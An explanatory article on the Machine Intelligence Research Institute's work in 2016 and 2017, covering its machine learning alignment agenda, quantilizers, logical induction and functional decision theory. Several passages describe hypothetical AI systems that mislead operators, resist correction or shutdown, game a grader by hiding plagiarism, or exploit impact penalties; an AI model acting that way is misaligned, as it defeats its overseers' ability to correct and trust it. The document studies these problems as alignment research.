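# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2016 and 2017

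## What was MIRI working on in 2016, and what became of its machine learning agenda?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) describes its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first the founders wanted to bring such AI about as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such AI safe. It took its present name in 2013. MIRI was small, with a research team of six in 2016. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) puts the budget at $1.65 million for 2015 and $1.75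 million for 2016.

MIRI studies AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their operators intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off or rewrites its goal. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have an incentive to gather resources, mislead its operators and resist correction, even without malice. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made this case and set out the agent foundations agenda, MIRI's research programme for the following years.

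The agenda had little to do with any AI system that existed then. Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing could never be enough for a system smarter than its makers. They cited an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator and instead used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. To trust a system in unforeseen situations, they argued, people need to know exactly what problem it should solve and why it ought to succeed. MIRI wanted a theoretical foundation for general reasoning like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody can run that search to the end, but a programmer who lacked the idea could hardly justify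 confidence in any shortcut.

Most of the open questions fell under what Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design, the search for complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. They included how an agent can learn about a world that contains it (naturalized induction), what makes a decision good (decision theory), and how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself (Vingean reflection, named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard such minds are to predict). Another was how to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because working it out takes too long. For example, a person may know every lever of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. MIRI's main result of 2016, logical induction, concerns this kind of uncertainty.

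### A second agenda, for machine learning

The agent foundations work was neutral about when advanced AI would arrive and how people would build it. By early 2016 some staff wanted to do research that assumed a particular answer. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had just produced a program that beat a world champion at Go. In May 2016 MIRI announced a new programme led by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. Their guiding question was what to do if methods much like the machine learning of the time turned out to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in reasoning across many fields.

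The researchers deliberately aimed for AI systems with limited goals. In a 2016 talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gave "cure cancer" and "build a million houses" as examples of suitable goals. People would help clarify the task and check the system's plans, and the system would do nothing beyond the task. Taylor set aside the alternative, a system that learns human values and then does whatever people would approve of on reflection, as too abstract for now. The researchers hoped that limited systems would be enough to avert the immediate risks of catastrophe, after which people could build more ambitious ones under less time pressure. They also worked on the assumption that AGI might come within a couple of decades. Taylor was not confident of any of this, and claimed only that the scenario deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

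*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight problems in July 2016. Some are about giving a system the right objective, and others are about limiting the damage when the objective is wrong.

The first is inductive ambiguity identification. Suppose every tank in a classifier's training photographs stands under a cloudy sky, and every photograph without a tank shows a sunny day. The classifier may have learned to detect clouds instead of tanks, so it should flag a photograph of a tank in sunshine as ambiguous and ask a person. "Knows What It Knows" learning does this by keeping every hypothesis that still fits the data. The program answers only where the remaining hypotheses agree to within a set margin, and otherwise asks. Researchers have proved that for small sets of simple hypotheses this works with a limited number of questions and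 no serious errors, provided one of the hypotheses is true. Nobody can guarantee that in the real world. Taylor tried to weaken this condition. In her version, the learner's prior Q can be wrong, but it must give every possible labelling f at least a fixed fraction of the probability that f has under the true distribution P, so that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

Two other problems rely on human examples or judgment. Robust human imitation means training a system to do what a trusted person would do. The usual method uses a second network to distinguish the imitation from real human behavior, and it fails if that network is too weak. For example, a network that can assess grammar but not content will reward grammatical nonsense. Informed oversight concerns work that a person cannot easily check. A program that writes stories for a human grader can plagiarize, and even a grader who is cleverer than the program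 may miss it, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose ideas inspired much of the list, had proposed training the system to submit each story with a report listing what it borrowed. Nobody knew what form of report would be broad enough to expose a trick that the designers had not thought of.

The rest concern systems that act more on their own. Generalizable environmental goals are goals about the world rather than sensor readings. A system told to put a sandwich in a room should not count a printed picture of one in front of the camera as success. Conservative concepts leave out atypical cases. A machine that has studied 100 burritos and must make more should not make minuscule ones, even though they are cheaper and still count as burritos. *New paper*, the MIRI post that introduced the agenda paper, uses a cooking robot to distinguish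 this from the tank problem. If the fridge is nearly empty and there is a cat in the kitchen, a robot that identifies ambiguity stops to ask whether cats are food, while a robot with conservative concepts assumes they are not.

Impact measures would penalize side effects. One proposal compares the world after the system acts with the world had it done nothing, and subtracts the difference from the system's score. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system told to build someone a house with low impact can improve its score by building the house and keeping the owner out, since an occupied house changes the owner's life. The goal of mild optimization is a system that does not try too hard.

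The last problem, averting instrumental incentives, covers a system's incentives around shutdown. A system rewarded for shutting down on request has an incentive to provoke the request, while a system without that reward has an incentive to prevent it. Designers would like the system to have no incentive either way, to keep its shutdown switch working, and to hold accurate beliefs about what the switch does. Taylor and colleagues knew of no design in 2016 that met all of these conditions. Making the system unsure of its own goal, so that it defers to its operators, helps only while it remains unsure, because the incentives return once it becomes confident of a wrong goal.

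Several of these problems also appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and other researchers, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published the same summer. It treats the tank problem as one of robustness to distributional change. Informed oversight resembles its problem of scalable oversight, and impact measures correspond to its problem of negative side effects. Conservative concepts and mild optimization have no close counterpart. Amodei and colleagues started from problems that engineers could already study in working systems, while Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still hold for systems far more capable than any that existed, and were willing to take up questions with almost no prior literature. MIRI placed the new agenda between "Concrete Problems" and agent foundations.

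### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

Taylor had published a detailed proposal for mild optimization in late 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested keeping a system from trying too hard by telling it to settle for a result that is good enough, but he had also seen the flaw in this. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty may first consider a plan to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would be acceptable because it meets the target.

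Taylor's quantilizer replaces the threshold with a random choice. It needs a base distribution over actions that people trust, such as how likely a human is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

The safety guarantee follows in a few lines. An action that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and every other action gets probability zero. So no action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now take any measure of harm that is never negative, and average it over the actions:

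expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

The designer can limit the harm without knowing what it is. With q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base, and with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If a human would cause some disaster once in a million tries, a quantilizer at 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit, and takes the one-in-a-million action every time if that action has the highest score. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy for someone who wants high utility but must assume the worst-case harm function compatible with a safe base.

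The method's safety and usefulness therefore both depend on the base distribution. If one human action in a thousand is disastrous, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 is guaranteed only to keep the chance of disaster to at most one in ten, which is still too high. The method is also weak at hard tasks, for the same reason that it is safe. A quantilizer at 0.01 does about as well as the best of a hundred human attempts. Those attempts are unlikely to include a cure for cancer, and making q small enough to find one would raise the limit on harm in the same proportion. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with quantilizers is the difficulty of finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% still solves the task.

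The bound also applies only to a single draw. MIRI noted that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that the increases in risk multiply. If the system quantilizes two steps separately at 0.01, a harmful combination of steps can become 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing does partly answer an old objection, that a system which only has to do well enough could build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer will seldom do this if building a maximizer is very rare under the base distribution.

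Other researchers took up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied it to agents whose reward signal is partly wrong, but left open how such an agent could set its own cutoff as it learns. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI compared quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but the question of where trusted distributions come from remained open.

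### How the agenda lapsed

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) expected modest progress from Taylor's group by the end of the year. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, scored progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI published the scores in April 2017. Work on the machine learning agenda fell mostly under the areas of error tolerance and value specification.

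| Area | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Soares was marking his own institute, and each mark reflects only the largest result in its area. Still, he had no obvious motive to mark the new agenda down, and its areas were the only ones that fell short in 2016. Taylor and LaVictoire left in the first half of 2017, according to a MIRI newsletter reposted by the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter also announced four new full-time researchers, including Demski. In its review of the year, MIRI (2018) called the eight problems highly important but "less obviously tractable" than its other work. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million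 in 2017, against an estimate of $2.25 million, and the largest cause of the gap was the researchers' departure from the agenda.

Taylor's own explanation was that the problems were very hard and that she had chosen them badly. She had chosen them because they seemed important and perhaps solvable, whereas researchers in logical uncertainty had a strong sense beforehand that a certain kind of solution must exist. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, and it was unclear whether anyone could even state mathematically what would count as a solution to a problem such as environmental goals. The work on ambiguity now seemed to her a dead end, though she was not sure.

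Taylor also admitted that she had led the agenda mostly in name. She had spent much of her time on other work, including the logical induction paper and trying to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. A very small group worked on the eight problems part of the time for about a year, mostly without experiments, and made little progress, so the agenda's lapse is weaker evidence about the problems themselves than it might seem.

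### The unpublished research

By April 2017 MIRI had a different plan. In that month's strategy update, it reported that its senior staff now expected AGI sooner than before. They cited the money and talent flowing into AI, and how easily fairly general methods had gone from losing to Go professionals to beating the best of them. The shift was moderate, and they still saw a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI by 2035.

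MIRI would now explore new research directions and keep the results to itself, at least through late 2017. It chose secrecy partly because published results might help others build AGI sooner, leaving less time for safety work, and partly for convenience, since researchers who do not publish do not have to weigh the danger of each finding. MIRI also began to hire software engineers.

A year and a half later, Soares (2018) outlined the directions in *2018 Update*. They came from ideas of Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent as a basis for optimization. Gradient descent trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers step by step to reduce error. Soares wanted a method that applied as widely and produced systems whose workings people could understand. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming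 language close to mathematical logic, and used the code to test intuitions.

This seems at odds with MIRI's 2017 statement that shorter timelines made it more likely that AGI would resemble present-day machine learning. MIRI was giving up the agenda based on that premise, and its new work set out to replace the foundations of machine learning altogether. Soares answered that a system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, however soon it arrived, so there was no use in improving its safety at the margins. He also did not expect the research to yield a method that engineers would adopt directly. The purpose was what he called deconfusion, which meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can handle easily using concepts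 developed since then.

Deconfusion is a reasonable aim, but outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has achieved it, especially when the work is secret. Soares conceded that the case rested mainly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to end soon.

The project lasted two more years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. It had moved too slowly for the time they thought remained. He could not tell whether the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame. By then MIRI was spending about $7.4 million a year, more than three times as much as in 2017. Some of the staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI continued its agent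 foundations research in public on a smaller scale. This research produced, among other things, a new mathematical framework for describing where an agent ends and its environment begins. MIRI was no more hopeful about others' alignment research.

In 2023 MIRI changed course again. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, including their own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had persuaded them that governments might listen. MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and argues for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

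## What is logical induction, and what did the paper prove?

Mathematicians often hold firm views about statements that nobody has proved. In 2016, for example, many were confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They also estimate probabilities for such statements. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, even though chance plays no part in whether N is prime. Logical induction is MIRI's theory of what makes such probabilities reasonable.

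Ordinary probability theory can't tell us how confident to be in a mathematical claim that hasn't been proved or disproved. By its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner whose probabilities obey all the laws) must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for every theorem, however long its proof. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested applying the law only after someone has proved that A implies B, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

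### Two partial answers

In April 2016 MIRI researchers published two papers that each solved part of the problem. "Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, was about logical relations between sentences. Suppose a slow program provably outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The probabilities of "the output on input n is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" should then add up to 1, even if nobody has had time to run the program. An inductively coherent reasoner's probabilities approach this sum along any series of such triplets that a program can generate quickly. Its probability for a contradiction must also approach zero, and its probabilities must converge along any series in which each sentence provably implies the next. The paper proved that these conditions make the probabilities fully consistent in the limit.

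"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, was about frequencies. If a tenth of the sentences in a series are true and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, each should get a probability of 10%. This is hard to learn when the answers arrive long after the predictions. For example, sentences might come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with each whole batch true or false depending on whether one distant digit of pi is even. A sensible forecaster gives each sentence 50%. But if a batch of a billion turns out to be true, this forecaster looks much worse than one who happened to say 100%. The remedy is to judge forecasters on predictions spaced widely enough that each answer arrives before the next prediction counts.

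According to MIRI, neither ability was very hard to achieve alone, but the simple algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while trying to achieve both. MIRI released the paper in September 2016.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction adapts an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for anyone who needs time to work things out, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the other party doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bets but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

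"Logical Induction" begins with a deductive process, a program that publishes more and more theorems. By day n it has published a finite list Dₙ. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

A market assigns each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. The prices must be computable.

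A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n. The orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously. For example, a trader that buys a share below 50 cents and sells it above 50 cents has to reduce its orders gradually as the price nears 50 cents, rather than switch abruptly from buying a whole share to selling one.

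On any given day many sentences are still unsettled, so Garrabrant and colleagues judge whether a trader beats the market by valuing its holdings in every world that is still possible. A world labels every sentence true or false, and it is possible on day n if it follows the rules for connectives such as "and" and "not" and agrees with Dₙ. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds possible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

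This also covers profits on shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

The logical induction criterion can now be stated in one line:

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

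### Why mispriced sentences can't stay mispriced

Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all provable but with longer and longer proofs, and the market keeps pricing each new sentence at 60 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that sentence, and then buys a share of whichever sentence is new that day. It exploits the market, because it gains 40 cents on every share, without end, and never has more than 60 cents at risk. It could do the same at any price that keeps falling short of $1 by a fixed margin, so in a logical inductor the prices of new sentences in the series must approach $1.

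The trader has to wait for each bet to settle. If it bought a share every day, it would collect unsettled bets faster than proofs arrived. Worlds in which all those bets fail would still be possible, so its potential losses would grow without limit. Checking whether a bet has settled can take too long for a polynomial-time program. In the proof, the trader on day n runs each check for at most n steps and treats a bet as unsettled until a check finishes.

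Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents. If the digits behave as though they were random, one such sentence in ten is true. A trader that sells a share receives 15 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, gaining 5 cents. If the price were below 10 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

The digits have to be far out in pi's expansion for this to work. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know that digit on day n, and the price would have to approach $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digit at position Ack(n, n). The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out. The result also assumes that traders can't find a usable pattern in these digits.

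### How the algorithm sets its prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof gives an algorithm, which has to prevent exploitation by infinitely many traders that all react to its prices.

It first pools the traders into a single firm. A computer can list every trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. The kth trader on the list joins the firm on day k, in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A version with budget b has its orders scaled down whenever they could bring its total losses above b dollars in a world that is still possible. The firm multiplies each version's orders by 2^(−k−b) and adds them up. With these weights, the budgets add up to only $2. If any trader can exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions can too, and the firm would then exploit the market as well, because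 the other versions can't lose enough to cancel that version's gains.

The second part of the algorithm is a market maker, which looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell:

new price of φ = old price of φ + shares of φ ordered, cut off at 0 and 1

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to those prices that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's gains over all days therefore total no more than $1. Since the firm can't exploit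 the market, no trader can.

Traders must respond continuously to prices because Brouwer's theorem requires continuity. Take a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, they would always trade. If their orders change continuously with the price, there is always a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. Defensive forecasting, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published in 2005, had already used continuity in the same way to find forecasts against which a given betting strategy makes no money.

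### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit. They derived its other properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, Pₙ(φ) → P∞(φ). If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits obey all the laws of probability. Provable sentences get 1, disprovable ones get 0, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided get a value strictly in between. If the price of an undecided sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on. It would spend at most $1 on an unlimited number of shares, and worlds in which each share is worth $1 would always remain possible.

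Other methods had already achieved consistency in the limit. The main attraction of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable before the proofs arrive. For any series of provable sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time,

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1

Once n is large enough, the price of φₙ is close to $1 by day n no matter how long the proof takes, even if it doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of his others. The prices also come to satisfy logical relations, such as the triplets whose prices must add up to $1, so every logical inductor is inductively coherent.

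The result on frequencies generalizes the example of pi. A series of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the series in which the frequency of true sentences differs from p. If the series is pseudorandom in this sense, Pₙ(φₙ) → p. A stronger version also covers the growing batches, whose sentences each get a probability close to 50%.

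Because the market is computable, some sentences of arithmetic are about its own prices. A logical inductor learns to price these accurately. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b, and not too near either, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") is close to 1 for large n. A logical inductor can also price paradoxical sentences. Let χₙ be true exactly if Pₙ(χₙ) < p, with p = 0.8. A price clearly below 80 cents would make the sentence true and the share worth $1, while a price clearly above would make the share worthless. The theorem is that Pₙ(χₙ) → p. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't predict which side it will fall on, and they see an 80% chance that it will fall just below.

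A logical inductor also relies on its later probabilities. Today's price of a sentence approaches today's expectation of its price on a chosen later date, so the market never predicts its own change of mind. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The market's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its unconditional probability for φ is low. This matters to MIRI because Vingean reflection requires an agent to trust reasoning that it can't yet carry out, and Kurt Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of such trust in systems that rely on proof alone. Logical inductors avoid this limit only partly. As n grows, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic gives a probability approaching 1 to the claim that the axioms yield no contradiction within f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But its probability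 that they never yield a contradiction stays below 1.

The last of the main theorems is about predicting observations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal but uncomputable predictor, the universal semimeasure M, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of bits and gives more weight to simpler ones. A logical inductor can do the same task if the bits are represented by new symbols that don't appear in its axioms. In the limit, it gives every finite string of bits σ more than a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. Formally, there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(σ) > C·M(σ) for every σ, where P∞ is the limit of the inductor's probabilities. No constant makes the reverse true, so some strings get far more probability from P∞ than from M.

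### Limits

These theorems describe what happens eventually and guarantee nothing about any particular day. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23. There also can't be a general, computable deadline by which the price of each provable sentence comes close to $1, because a computer could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. Practical use would require some assurance that the prices are good by a certain time, which the criterion doesn't provide.

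The algorithm is also extremely inefficient, since it goes through all possible traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". They hoped it would be useful as Solomonoff's predictor has been. Nobody can run that predictor either, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. They left open whether a small set of fast traders, in a limited field, would learn logical patterns well.

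Another weakness is that nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it has no way to prioritize questions itself. It also can't become certain of every true general law by seeing more and more instances. Will Sawin and Demski had shown in 2013 that no computable method can do this and still have certain other properties that logical inductors have. Finally, there are no guarantees about what a logical inductor would conclude from a false assumption, though MIRI wanted that kind of reasoning for decision theory.

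The final probabilities that a logical inductor converges to, P∞, would themselves fail the criterion if a market used them from the first day. A trader could bet on a string of undecided bits, always choosing the less likely continuation. The bets would cost at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and in some possible world all of them would win. A logical inductor avoids this exploitation by raising its prices in response to the bets. The exploitability of P∞ doesn't undermine any of the theorems, but it makes the criterion harder to accept as a full definition of good reasoning.

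### Reception and later work

MIRI (2016) noted in its October newsletter that two blogs had discussed the paper: Shtetl-Optimized, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics and philosophy. Aaronson had commented on the work before it came out, and his argument that logical uncertainty calls for computational complexity theory had helped inspire it.

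Yuan, who wrote the Café post, was excited by the paper and hoped it would shed light on informal probabilistic arguments in mathematics. The philosopher David Corfield replied that it had little to offer on the question that interested him most, why mathematicians come to believe a particular conjecture. His example was the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them of both, though none of it bore directly on Poincaré's. Corfield thought analogies were central to such judgments.

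Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's co-authors, answered that a logical inductor does learn from analogies if they take the form of two series of sentences that tend to be true or false together. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could be put this way. Benson-Tilsen then made a more general argument. If mathematicians' creative leaps follow some procedure that runs in polynomial time, one of the traders uses that procedure, and the market must eventually do at least as well. This is correct, but like the theorems, it puts no limit on how long the market may take to catch up. It also doesn't explain how the procedure works. Yuan regarded that as a question for cognitive science, separate from how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

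Two other mathematicians suggested different approaches. Terence Tao pointed to Barak's *A different type of pseudo* (2015), which compares the probability that a remote ancestor had blue eyes with a probability for a remote digit of pi. Barak had proposed a Bayesian form of complexity theory to deal with such cases, though Tao noted that it did not yet have much rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. Logical induction leaves this out, in that it offers no way to choose what to think about. Soares replied that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality.

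A favorable review of the paper later helped persuade Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, to increase its support for MIRI. In 2017 Garrabrant and his co-authors published a shorter version, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Other researchers began exploring the criterion within weeks of its release. One early result was that the set of logical inductors is not convex, so a weighted average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

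Vanessa Kosoy extended the betting approach beyond logic in "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models" (2017). An incomplete model describes only part of what will happen, such as that every second bit in a sequence is zero, and leaves the rest open. A standard Bayesian forecaster needs hypotheses that assign a probability to everything, and it can fail to learn that every second bit is zero if none of them fit the other bits. Kosoy showed how to build a forecaster from any countable list of incomplete models. If the true source of the data satisfies one of the models, the forecasts converge to satisfying it too.

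## What is functional decision theory, and how do philosophers judge it?

Besides logical induction, which concerns what to believe, MIRI's major theoretical work of these years was on decision theory, the study of which act is rational for someone with given beliefs and goals. Philosophers have long been divided between two theories. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen, while under causal decision theory, one should choose the act that would cause the best results. In October 2017, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third rule, which is to ask what would follow if one's decision procedure produced each possible answer.

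Causal and functional decision theory lead to different choices when two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other person does, so causal agents (people who follow causal decision theory) both defect and get $1,000 each. A functional agent reasons that the other person will reach the same conclusion she does, so the only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, and she cooperates.

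The idea had developed mostly outside academic journals. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on Less Wrong, an online forum. An updateless agent picks the best plan for responding to whatever she might observe, as judged before she observes anything. Yudkowsky published his timeless decision theory in 2010. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes functional decision theory as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

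### Three rules and Newcomb's problem

All three theories tell an agent to choose the act a with the highest expected value. They disagree about how to calculate it. With V for the value of the outcome and E for the expectation, the agent maximizes:

- Evidential: E(V | Act = a)
- Causal: E(V | do(Act = a))
- Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

An evidential agent treats her own act as evidence and updates her beliefs about everything that correlates with it. A causal agent imagines an intervention that changes only her act and whatever it causes. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. A functional agent instead imagines intervening on the output of her decision function, whose inputs are her probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and her observations x. Her act changes with the output, and so does anything else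 that depends on the same function, such as a prediction by someone who has modeled her reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would leave the other pink.

The rules give different advice in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already left. For evidential and functional agents alike, the expected values are:

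one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

A causal agent can't use these figures, because her act doesn't cause the prediction. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

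### Where the theories part

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer. People without it have a 1% chance, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains, although refraining can't remove a lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke. The lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's reasoning, so a functional agent holds her chance of cancer fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares put her gain from smoking at $1,000 × p, where p is her probability of having the lesion, because in their model the version of her decision function that loves smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion.

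They nevertheless call the problem "badly confused", because the agent has to be unsure of her own desires, and because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of anything. They prefer a case in which an agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying only changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives, and people who pay have termites as often as people who refuse.

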